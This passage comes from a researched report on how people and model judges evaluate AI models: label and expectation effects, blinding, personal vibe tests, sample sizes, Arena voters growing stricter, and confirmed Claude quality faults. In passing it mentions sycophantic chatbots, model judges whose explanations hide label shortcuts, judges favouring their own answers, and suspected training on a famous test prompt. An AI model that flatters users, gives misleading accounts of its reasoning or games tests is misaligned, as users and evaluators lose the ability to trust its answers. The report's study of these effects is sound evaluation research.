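The difference in models makes another finding harder to interpret. In the letter-string task, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, and their submissions were closer to the model's wording. Morabito and colleagues attribute this to the description, but a weak model's poor answers may also lead people to send a string of short corrections.

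The link between met expectations and better ratings doesn't show which caused which. Participants reported for themselves whether the model had met their expectations, rather than being assigned to a condition, and they did so in the same session in which they rated it. Someone who had come to like the model for any reason would probably say that it had done as well as expected. The confidence measure has the same problem, but less so, because its questions were about the participant's own ability.

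The lack of a clear correlation with quality is informative, but a weak one remains possible because, with 162 people, each coefficient is uncertain by about 0.15 either way. The grades were also noisy, which weakens any correlation with them, although they were good enough to separate the tiers. On a sample of submissions, GPT-5's grades had a correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters, about the same as the human raters had with each other. The participants never learned their grades, so they could respond only to differences in quality that they noticed themselves.

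Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards, but their experiment doesn't provide the evidence for this. Every participant was told a model name, which was false for two-thirds of them. There was no blind condition, so the experiment doesn't show how the same people would have rated the models without a name. Arena's ranking uses only blind votes. Each vote also compares two answers, so a general belief that chatbots are brilliant or useless applies to both and largely cancels out.

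They recommend hiding the model's identity, which Arena already does, or measuring what the judges expect. They also describe the benefit of blinding as an open question, since a voter may recognise a model from its answer. The experiment applies much more directly to ratings people give while they can see the model's name, such as customer satisfaction surveys and reviews on social media.

### Other experiments with false labels

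*From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) tested how expectations affect human and model judges in two experiments with a total sample of 1,260. The experiments used short statements to raise or lower expectations, then asked for ratings of equally good suggestions. Both kinds of judge gave higher ratings when led to expect more, and the distortion grew with the mismatch between expectation and quality. This is assimilation, without the reversal that food researchers sometimes find when the mismatch is large.

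According to Sun and colleagues, people tended to adjust their ratings unconsciously, while models changed theirs in a consistent and traceable way. However, in *The Silent Judge* (2025), models favoured answers labelled as new over those labelled as old, and their explanations rarely mentioned the label. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports similar hidden shortcuts in judgments of factual answers and creative writing. A researcher can trace the bias by changing the label and comparing the verdicts, but not by reading the model's explanation.

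Many other experiments change whether a text appears to come from a person or a machine. In *Label Effects*, people and models both trusted the same text more when its label named a human author. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found a similar preference for literary passages, and it persisted when the label credited "an award-winning AI". These results show that labels affect judgments, but they provide little evidence about whether people would prefer an answer because it came from GPT rather than Claude.

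Most experiments on how model names affect judgments have used models as the judges, and their results conflict. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude assess each other's texts under true and false names. In one comparison, Claude's score fell from 60% under its own name to about 18% under Gemini's. But names hardly mattered in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), in which eight models each ranked eight answers to 200 medical questions, with and without the names of the models that wrote them. Seeing the names weakened the judges' tendency to favour their own answers, but by less than a tenth of a place. This experiment used only true names, so it didn't test how much false names can mislead a judge.

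Changing the label also had small effects in a much larger experiment with people. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter or agree with the user. A notice that they were talking to an AI made no detectable difference. A warning about the effects of sycophancy lowered their rating of the answers' quality by 0.14 standard deviations. This was just under 0.15, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest effect worth attention.

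In placebo studies, people believe that an AI is helping them when there isn't one. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, asked 66 people to identify letters that flashed on a screen. They told half that an AI would improve their performance and the other half that it would worsen it. Both groups expected to do better with the AI, and still believed this after the task. In a second experiment, online with 95 people, a negative description again didn't lower expectations. The descriptions didn't override the beliefs about AI that people already held.

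A more recent placebo study, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), found no effect of higher expectations on the experience itself. In the study, 28 people used the same ordinary computer mouse three times, and for two of those times they were falsely told that AI was assisting them. They expected to do better with the AI, but afterwards they rated the mouse as no easier to use and the task as no less work. Their speed and accuracy didn't change. The study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small one.

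Expectations may matter more when quality is harder to judge, which could explain these mixed results. People know at once whether they have clicked on a target, but the quality of a joke or a piece of advice is less clear. An MIT Media Lab experiment reported by Scientific American fits this explanation. Giving people different expectations of a chatbot affected how they saw one that generated its replies with machine learning, but not a simpler one. Morabito and colleagues also found the largest differences in behaviour on the letter strings, their most open-ended task. But that task always came last, so the differences may have grown during the session regardless of the task.

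### What blinding removes and what remains

Blinding removes the effect of a model's reputation, price and brand, as long as the judge can't work out which model wrote the answer. This helps most when many people's verdicts are averaged. A single user may be right to give some weight to reputation, because a few prompts are weak evidence and the reputation may rest on thousands of other people's trials. But if everyone does this, the same reputation gets counted again with every verdict.

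Suppose a model deserves 5 out of 10 and has a reputation for being a 7. If each user's verdict is 60% their own trial and 40% the reputation, the average settles at

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8

Adding more users averages out the luck in individual trials, but the extra 0.8 remains. Hiding the model's name from users removes this particular error.

Blinding also hides things that a buyer may reasonably care about, such as price. A company may be right to choose a model that gives slightly worse answers at a tenth of the price. A blind verdict is useful for judging the answers alone, and the company can consider price afterwards.

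Blinding doesn't hide anything in the answer itself, including its length, formatting and friendly tone. Similarly, Klimczak and colleagues' tasters didn't know what was in the oat yogurt, but they could see its colour and rated it 3.0 out of 9, compared with 7.3 for the dairy yogurt's. Whether the effect of colour is a bias depends on what the researcher wants to know. Colour is part of the pleasure of eating yogurt, but it is a distraction in a test of flavour, so Vanek and colleagues had their participants taste in a booth with green light. A researcher can edit two language model answers to the same length and layout, but voters would then be judging the edited versions rather than what the models wrote.

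The medical experiment shows that much bias can remain after the models' names are hidden. The eight models favoured their own answers even when they couldn't see any names, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* concludes that the label was not the main cause. Something in the text, perhaps a familiar style or the same medical assumptions, was enough to cause the bias.

Blinding doesn't change a judge's standards. Some judges are stricter than others, and the same judge may become stricter as models improve. Asking which of two answers is better avoids this problem, because each judge applies the same standard to both. But it doesn't help when one judge wants a short answer and another wants every step explained.

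## Personal trials and published anecdotes

When people want different things from an answer, a crowd's average judgment may suit none of them. Someone choosing a model for their own work can avoid this problem by trying each model on their own tasks and judging the answers by their own standards. Vibe testers do this with varying degrees of care.

### How people test models for themselves

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Habba and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media. Nearly all had a technical background and used AI every day. Of the respondents, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had encountered one that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing two models' answers side by side. When asked how they judged the answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity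 and 41% fit with their workflow.

The sample is small, and people who enjoy comparing models were probably more likely to respond. The 86% figure is also weak evidence against benchmarks, because a person could answer yes after a single surprise among all the models they had tried. But the 92% figure suggests that vibe testing is not only a matter of taste, since these people are looking for correct answers, often on work they know well enough to check.

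Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. Each described at least one concrete test and gave a personal judgment. The researchers searched for phrases such as "feels" and "I prefer" and aimed for variety, so the collection shows what vibe tests look like but not how common each kind is. They used two language models to extract the individual tests, and they note in a footnote that they chose these models by vibe-testing.

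This material led to a two-part definition of a vibe test, in which users adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answer. Their requests vary in type of task, difficulty, context and how much they leave unsaid. They judge answers on correctness and clarity, but also on tone, how tiring the answer is to read and how readily the model follows instructions. Two careful testers can therefore reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake, so their disagreement doesn't show that they are unreliable. Checking their reliability would require repeating each person's test.

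### When the preferred model changes

Itzhak and colleagues automated the process to see how much personal prompts and criteria affect the result. They invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had a language model rewrite programming problems from two benchmarks as each user might phrase them. Two models answered each rewritten problem, and a panel of language models compared the answers from that user's point of view, once in each order. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won. Otherwise, the winner was chosen by the panel's preferences, weighted by what that user was supposed to care about.

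The table gives the share of problems on one benchmark that GPT-5.1 won against the older GPT-4o and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

| Simulated user | Against GPT-4o, original prompt | Against GPT-4o, personal prompt | Against GPT-OSS-20B, original prompt | Against GPT-OSS-20B, personal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9% | 94% | 3% | 77% |
| Intermediate | 16% | 77% | 1% | 55% |
| Researcher | 63% | 97% | 8% | 43% |
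| Advanced developer | 88% | 82% | 91% | 58% |

For the beginner and the intermediate learner, the preferred model flipped in both contests. Rewording the problems without adding anything personal changed the results by at most seven percentage points. The preference probably flipped because GPT-5.1 tends to give a bare solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explains its answers like a tutor. Unlike the original prompts, the personal ones indicated that the user was a beginner.

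The criteria had a large effect too. On the same original prompts, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B 3% of the time under the beginner's criteria and 91% of the time under the advanced developer's. Other pairs of models showed smaller shifts. The preference between two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 flipped only for the advanced developer.

No real users took part in these contests, and a model told to judge as a beginner may apply a stereotype more strictly than any actual beginner would. The judges for the contests in the table were GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B, so GPT-5.1 helped judge its own answers in both contests and GPT-OSS-20B did so in one. Both models may have favoured their own answers, as models did when ranking medical answers. Six graduate students checked a small sample of the verdicts. They agreed with the model judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but the sample included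 only comparisons on which at least two judges had already agreed. On the personal prompts, where the flips occurred, agreement was low, and the researchers call the check inconclusive. The experiment makes it plausible that personal prompts and criteria can reverse a verdict, but it doesn't show how often they do so for real people.

### Why one's own tasks can be the right test

The best argument for a personal trial is about sampling. Suppose 80% of someone's requests are for letters and 20% are for spreadsheets. Model A gives the better letter 60% of the time but the better spreadsheet only 30% of the time. Over this person's work, A wins

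0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 54%

On a benchmark with the proportions reversed, A would win only 36% of the time. Adding questions would make that estimate more precise, but this person would still choose the wrong model by relying on the benchmark.

In *Giving your AI a Job Interview* (One Useful Thing), the management professor Ethan Mollick points out that the few robust benchmarks concentrate on mathematics, science, reasoning and coding, which leaves little evidence of how well models handle writing, business advice or empathy. He therefore keeps dozens of private tests, such as asking for a paragraph about a person with 47 words left to speak in their life.

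In one test, Mollick looked at how models judge business ideas, which hardly any benchmark covers. He asked several models to rate a pitch for a dubious company that delivers guacamole by drone, ten times each, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model was fairly consistent with itself, but some gave ratings three or four points higher than others. Mollick would have given the idea a 2 at most. The repeated runs make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap. But a model that rates one pitch generously may be strict about another, so a firm that wants to know how a model judges business ideas should try many pitches.

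People prefer different models, which makes personal trials more useful. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) computed separate rankings for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena and compared each with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04, or almost none, with Bradley–Terry ratings. They conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

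This conclusion is too strong for the data. The users asked an average of 59 questions each, and the dataset covered 20 models, so a typical model appeared in about six of a user's comparisons. Even 115 people with identical tastes would produce very different rankings from so few votes. The gap between the two correlations also suggests noise, because both methods used the same votes. A better check would be to split each person's votes in half and test whether the two halves agree with each other more than with other people's votes.

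Gârbacea and colleagues found that a user's topics and writing style predicted that user's ranking of models better than the average ranking did, with 35% less error for Elo and 12% less for Bradley–Terry. But they tuned and tested their prediction models on the same users, and there were only 18 of them. Personal tastes in models surely differ, but we can't tell from this study by how much.

Personal trials can also reveal faults that the designer of a formal test didn't think of, because people stumble on them while using a model for real work. This advantage doesn't depend on taste. Shen and colleagues named the practice in *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021), which describes ordinary users finding harmful algorithmic behavior that formal audits had trouble detecting. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022)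 explains that formal audits can miss faults that appear only in a particular context, or that only people in that context recognize as harmful. Both works cover algorithms in general, but the reasoning fits chatbots well, since people use them for almost anything.

### How personal trials go wrong

In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, tried xAI's Grok 3 for about two hours. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), he put it around the level of OpenAI's strongest models and slightly above two rivals. He called this a quick vibe check, and an expert can learn a lot in two hours. But he knew which model he was using, and that knowledge can bias a judgment towards the model's reputation. Establishing that one model is slightly better than another also takes far more prompts than he could have tried in that time.

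Suppose two models are equally good for a user, so each has a one-in-two chance of giving the better answer. The user tries three prompts, and the new model wins all three. The probability of this is

½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛

so it happens by chance one time in eight. One model or the other will win all three a quarter of the time. Even five wins out of five isn't significant at the usual two-sided 5% level, because a clean sweep by either model has a probability of 6.25%. Six out of six is the shortest run that passes, at about 3%.

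Choosing which prompts to report after seeing the results weakens the evidence further. If someone tries ten prompts on two equal models, their favourite has a 95% chance of winning at least three. They can then post those three as typical examples without inventing anything. A similar problem arises if the tester keeps going until the favourite is three wins ahead, which will eventually happen even if the models are equal.

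Habit can also favour the model a person already uses. Olshansky, an engineer who argues that vibe checks are good enough for most purposes, tried Meta's Llama 3 and stayed with GPT-4 without a formal comparison. He likens getting used to a model to building rapport with a colleague, and quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who needs a few weeks with a model to learn its strengths and weaknesses. A long trial gives the new model a fairer chance and covers many more tasks. But it also gives the user more time to learn how to phrase requests for that model, so some of the improvement may come from better prompts.

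Testers may not know which model they tried. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Mollick complained that someone asking "GPT-5" would sometimes get the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, as Willison (2025) reported. Two people could have disagreed about GPT-5 because they had used different models under the same name.

### Which results people publish

Suppose 1,000 people each compare the same two equally good models on three prompts. About 125 will see the first model win every time, and another 125 will see the second win every time. If only these people post, readers will find about 250 confident reports that contradict each other and nothing from the 750 or so with mixed results. One commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a discussion of the early model GPT-3, remarked that people like to share good samples and critics like to share bad ones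 even more.

Scientists have made the same mistake. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares some research on whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. When the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Ape-language researchers noted the most impressive signs without asking whether they could have occurred by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. A chatbot user who already knows the answer can similarly prompt the right reply by rephrasing the question until it appears.

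In what is probably the best-known informal test of AI models, Willison asks each new model to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. Willison has called the test "deeply unscientific" (Willison (2026)). The test is so famous that people suspect AI companies of training for it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), Willison replied that a company that did this would get caught, because its models would draw other animals on other vehicles noticeably worse.

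*Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) tested whether models do better on the famous prompt, a pelican riding a bicycle, than on similar prompts. Castillo combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts and gave each one to seven models three times, which produced 1,008 drawings. A language model then rated the drawings from 1 to 5. One of GLM-5.2's pelicans looked slightly better than its other drawings. After adjusting for the difficulty of each animal and vehicle, however, GLM-5.2's advantage on the famous prompt was 0.35 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

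All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, but this is weaker evidence of a memorised picture than it seems, because 81% of all the bicycle drawings and 78% of all the pelicans also faced right. Castillo's estimates are uncertain by about 0.6 points either way, and nobody checked whether the judge would give the same ratings again, so the experiment can't rule out a small amount of training on pelicans. It cost about $80.

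Anecdotes can still be a good source of questions for a proper test. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, started from widely shared posts about models failing at simple tasks, such as counting objects in a picture. They wrote new questions of the same kinds and kept only those that at least one model in a test group got wrong. The final 544 questions are meant to be easy for people and embarrassing for a model to miss.

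The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Individual people got 91% of the original questions right, even though Kelly and colleagues had dropped every question that more than one person in four got wrong. The viral posts had identified real weaknesses, especially in vision, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. But anyone who judged the models by those posts would have greatly overestimated how often they fail. If 10,000 people try a question that a model gets wrong 3% of the time, about 300 of them will see a wrong answer they can post.

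### What a single example can establish

Showing that a model fails at a task takes less evidence than showing that one model is better than another. If a model's answer is that a contract has no termination clause when it has one, and anyone who runs the same prompt gets the same mistake, then the model fails on that prompt. That failure can be reason enough not to use the model for contracts, and successes on other prompts would not disprove it. But "A is better than B" is a claim about an average over many tasks, so A can beat B on one prompt and still lose on most others.

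Anyone reporting a failure should save the exact prompt, model version and settings so that others can reproduce it, and should run the prompt several times in fresh conversations. Readers learn much more from a count, such as nine failures in ten runs, than from a screenshot. Even a consistent failure can depend on the settings. The commenter on GPT-3 described a prompt that always produced the wrong answer at temperature zero, because the most probable words led to it. At a higher temperature, with several answers generated and ranked, the model would have been right nearly every time.

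A failure also says less about what a model can do than a success does. Gwern (2020), a writer who experimented extensively with GPT-3, put it this way: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." When GPT-3 seemed to fail, Gwern could nearly always find a prompt and settings that worked. A long, correct program is strong evidence that a model can write such programs, whereas a broken one may be the result of a bad prompt or an unlucky run. (Successes on yes-or-no questions prove less, because a guess is right half the time.)

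*Humanity's First Exam* shows how large the gap between ability and reliability can be. Its questions come in families of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues estimated how models would do with four attempts at each variant. The top five models got at least one of the 16 attempts right in every family, so none of their failures showed that they couldn't answer a whole type of question. But they got all 16 right in only 86% of families on average. Someone who posts that one of these models can't do a task would therefore usually be wrong, though they would sometimes be right to say that it can't do the task reliably.

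The 86% figure also shows that the errors are concentrated. If every attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The models made no errors on most families but failed repeatedly on a few, and other people can reproduce those failures.

Seeing no failures in a small number of runs doesn't show that a model rarely fails. After 20 runs without a mistake, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, since a model that fails that often would complete 20 runs without a mistake about 5% of the time.

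### How many comparisons are enough

For "A is better than B", a tester can work out the necessary number of comparisons in advance. Let p be the share of comparisons that B would win in the long run, ignoring ties. If the models are equally good for this tester, p is 0.5. In a test with n decisive comparisons, B's share of wins will then vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 ÷ √n. At the two-sided 5% level, B's lead is significant if its share of wins is above

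0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5 ÷ √n

If B really is better, its share will vary around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)) ÷ √n. For an 80% chance of passing the threshold, known as 80% power, p has to lie 0.842 of these standard deviations above it. Solving for n gives

n = ((0.98 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5))²

This is the formula from *Sample sizes required*, in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, applied to an even contest. Because wins come in whole numbers, the handbook also gives a correction that adds 1 ÷ (p − 0.5) comparisons.

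| True preference for B | Decisive comparisons | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 52 |
| 65% | 85 | 92 |
| 60% | 194 | 204 |
| 55% | 783 | 803 |

Halving a model's lead roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. At three minutes per comparison, a 70% preference takes less than two and a half hours to detect, while a 55% preference takes 783 comparisons, or 39 hours. An individual who would need that many comparisons to see a difference loses little by choosing the cheaper model. But a company that sends a model thousands of tasks a day may care about a 55% preference, which is one reason Mollick considers vibes good enough for individuals but not for organisations.

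Small samples also limit researchers' tests. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) tried to make a small model's Chinese prose sound less artificial and tested the results in two blind rounds of 24 and 16 pairs. Qian calculated that these rounds could detect only preferences of 85% or more, so a null result did not rule out a real improvement.

### A blind test from start to finish

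Suppose a grant writer uses model A and is considering switching to model B. She decides that only a preference of 70% or more for B would justify switching, so she needs 47 decisive comparisons. She expects a quarter of all comparisons to be ties, so she plans 63.

The grant writer first chooses the tasks, before seeing any answers from B. She takes every fifth request from her recent work until she has 63, so she can't pick the ones that A handles badly. Carlini (2024), in *My benchmark for large language models*, built nearly 100 tests in a similar way, from past conversations with models. ezyang (2025), a programmer who recommends such personal benchmarks, suggests posting the results instead of vague claims that a new model is incredible. She should keep the prompts private, though, so that developers can't train on them.

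She then writes down what counts as a better answer and fixes the model versions and settings. A friend runs each prompt once on both models in fresh conversations, saves the first answer from each and removes any model names. The friend tosses a coin to decide which answer goes on the left and keeps the record of which model wrote which answer.

The friend also mixes in 12 pairs in which both answers come from the same model. These resemble the hidden duplicates in wine judging, except that two answers from one model can differ in quality, so preferring one isn't necessarily a mistake. Identical texts wouldn't work because the grant writer would recognise them at once. To test her repeatability, the friend can show her a few earlier pairs again a week later with the sides swapped.

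A few pairs with a known right answer would test whether the grant writer notices errors. The friend could copy a good answer and change the application deadline in one version. Qian tested judges with pairs like these, and the human rater got at most 75% right on material where a language model judge did much better. If the grant writer doesn't notice the wrong deadlines, more comparisons won't help her detect that kind of mistake.

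She judges all the pairs before looking at the key, marking each one "left", "right" or "tie". At the end she guesses which model wrote each answer. If her guesses are nearly all correct, the blinding has probably failed, and her opinion of the models may have influenced her verdicts.

Suppose the 63 real pairs produce 15 ties, 33 wins for B and 15 for A. B has won 69% of the 48 decisive comparisons. It needed only 32 wins for statistical significance, so the result is unlikely to be luck. The plausible range for her true preference for B is still wide, from about 56% to 82%. If B had won 27 of the 48, the range would have been about 42% to 70%, too wide for her to conclude that the models were equal.

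She preferred one answer in nine of the 12 same-model pairs (75%) and in 76% of the pairs that compared A with B. She picks a winner about as often when the models are the same, so any single win is very weak evidence that one model is better. The overall score of 33 to 15 is still good evidence of a difference, because ordinary variation between answers would have favoured A about as often as B.

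## Complaints that a model has got worse

Unlike the grant writer, who compares two models on the same day, someone who complains that a model has got worse is comparing today's answers with answers they remember, usually to different questions. People have made such complaints about almost every widely used model, and several kinds of change can cause them.

The developer may have put a different model behind the same product name. The model may also be the same but run with different hardware, settings or hidden instructions. Users may give the model harder tasks as they learn to trust it. Different people may be complaining, for instance if sceptics arrive after the early enthusiasts, or the same people may have raised their standards after using something better.

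Some people would complain even if the model hadn't changed. Suppose a model gives a bad answer one time in ten, and 100,000 people each ask it 20 questions a day. The average person gets two bad answers that day, but about 1,100 people get six or more, and some of them will conclude that the model has broken. Chance therefore produces a steady number of complaints. This can't explain a sudden increase, but it makes the start of a real one hard to notice.

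### Stricter verdicts on unchanged models

To tell a change in the judges from a change in the model, a researcher needs blind votes on an unchanging model over a long period. Arena's early records contain such votes. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of frozen models. They counted a model as frozen if its developer published it as a fixed, dated version, such as gpt-4-0314, or if it was open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained files. They excluded model names that could refer to a changing model.

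When an Arena voter picks one answer, that is a relative verdict. A vote for "both are bad" is an absolute one, because it means that neither answer was good enough. If a and b are the qualities the voter perceives in the two answers, and r is the lowest quality the voter accepts, the voter rejects both when

max(a, b) < r

Suppose the answers are worth 6 and 4. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks the first, and a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both, although the first is still better.

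Arena kept adding and retiring models, so the overall share of rejections mixes changes in the voters with changes in the models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore compared each pair only with itself:

share of "both are bad" = the pair's own baseline + β × months since May 2023

The baseline accounts for how good the two models in a pair are, and β is the change over time common to all pairs. The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), and the average share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

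Most pairs had much shorter records. The typical vote came from a pair with about two months of data, and 92% of the votes date from 2024, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu had to estimate the long-term trend by combining many overlapping periods. Among the few pairs with at least six months of votes, the rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month.

Relative verdicts were steadier. When voters picked a winner between models of different strength, they picked the stronger one about two-thirds of the time, and this share showed no trend in 2024. Over the 7.4 months of data from that year, it plausibly moved by no more than 1.9 points either way, while rejections rose by about 14 points. In the early months of the 2023 data, when few people voted, the stronger model's share fell by up to 9.4 points, so the evidence for stable relative verdicts covers only the later period.

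The models on Arena improved a great deal over the same months. A typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of all votes that rejected both answers stayed about the same, at 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. The rejection rate alone would not have shown that the models had improved.

### Ruling out other causes

The rise could still come from the prompts, how the models were served, Arena's interface or a changing crowd of voters. Chen, Zheng and Zhu repeated the analysis in ways that should shrink the trend if one of these caused it.

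| Analysis | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for prompt content and conversation | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts, single question | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Models with stable answer length only | 1.16 |
| Within periods between any two interface changes | 1.03 |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
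| Same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The check on prompts is limited because Arena's log contains no text, only labels such as the language, whether the prompt involves code, and seven tags for things like complexity. These labels explain only about 2% of the variation in rejections within a pair, so prompts may have become harder in ways that the labels miss. A short trick question, such as how many times a letter occurs in a word, could count as easy even though many models of the time would get it wrong.

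Chen, Zheng and Zhu calculated how much the tags would have to miss for hidden features of the prompts to cancel the rise. If hidden features affected the rise as strongly as the measured ones, the two together would have to explain 23% of the variation, about twelve times what the measured ones explain alone. Harder prompts are therefore unlikely to account for the whole rise, but may account for part of it.

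A frozen model's settings can also change from one month to the next. A new hidden instruction or a lower length limit would usually change the length of the model's answers, which the log records. The rise persists among models whose answers stayed the same length, but the answers of only 8 of the 40 models the researchers checked did so, and some faults make answers worse without changing their length.

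The rise was slightly larger when the analysis compared each voter with their own earlier votes, so new, more critical visitors cannot explain all of it. The later newcomers arrived, the stricter they were from their first vote, so people must have brought at least some of the strictness with them. These comparisons are approximate because Arena identified voters by network address. A whole office may share one address, and one person may use several.

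Nobody measured the voters' standards directly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu attribute to the voters whatever the measured alternatives don't explain, and they can't tell whether people wanted more from an answer or had become better at noticing its flaws. They also can't establish that better AI was the cause, because the average strength of Arena's models rose almost linearly over time, and many other things may have too. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make a voter harsher in the next, so if better models did raise people's standards, they did so gradually.

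The data end in August 2024, and the pace may have changed since. Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose testing the cause directly by having people use stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers.

### Removing the drift with frozen references

A platform can correct absolute verdicts for this drift without knowing what caused it. Suppose the share of "both are bad" verdicts on one model's pairs has risen from 15% to 23%. The platform estimates how much that share has risen over the same months across all the frozen pairs that don't include the model. If it has risen by 7 points, only 1 point of the 8-point rise could be due to the model.

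Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this correction on the 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 showed a significant rise in rejections, and the average was 1.40 points a month. A company that tracked each model separately would have concluded that nearly all were getting worse. After the correction, the average was 0.19 points a month. Three models still showed a significant rise, and one showed a significant fall.

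Separate faults in individual models probably don't explain such a uniform pattern, because models from several developers would have had to decline at about the same pace. But the correction works equally well whether the public became stricter or the prompts became harder, since both affect every pair. It would also hide a fault that hit every model at once. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest fixed pairs of saved prompts and answers as a stricter reference, because then only the judges can change. They also recommend publishing the uncorrected figure as well, since people's needs may really have grown, and a product that no longer meets them has a problem.

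### Early evidence of a changed model

The best-known early case concerns ChatGPT. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, with instructions to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

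Half of the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 answered "composite" 98.7% of the time, so it was about as accurate as random guessing. It had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without the instruction to think step by step, even the March version got only 59.6% right. The June version had therefore mainly become worse at following that instruction, which hurt anyone who relied on it. But GPT-4 had improved on questions that required combining several facts.

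Random variation can't explain changes of this size. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same version's answers differed only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when it was asked again. On a second mathematical task, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers differed between March and June. The 2026 paper also describes a more recent test in which Kirgis and colleagues ran ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two runs.

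### Faults that providers confirmed

In August 2025 users of Anthropic's Claude began to report worse answers. Anthropic eventually found three separate faults in its infrastructure, which it described in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). One began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, rising to a peak of 16% on 31 August. Even at the lower rate, someone who sends 100 requests has a 55% chance of hitting the fault at least once, if the faulty requests fall at random.

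Anthropic confirmed two of the faults on 9 September, five weeks after the first began, in its incident log *Model output quality* (2025). It also credited detailed user reports there with helping it to isolate the faults. The early reports had looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

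The next large wave of complaints, in spring 2026, was about Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and editing programs. The company published its explanation on 23 April in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | Faster but less thorough work |
| Fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March–10 April | Forgetful and repetitive behaviour |
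| Hidden instruction to keep answers short | 16–20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic confirmed the three causes 50 days after the first change took effect. By then some users had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users described very different symptoms because the changes affected different people at different times.

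Users often suspect that a provider is weakening its model on purpose. Anthropic denies ever doing this, and the underlying models had not changed. But it had deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort to make the tool faster, even though its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence on most tasks. It announced the change inside the product, yet most users kept the new default, and many then complained, accurately, that the tool had become less intelligent.

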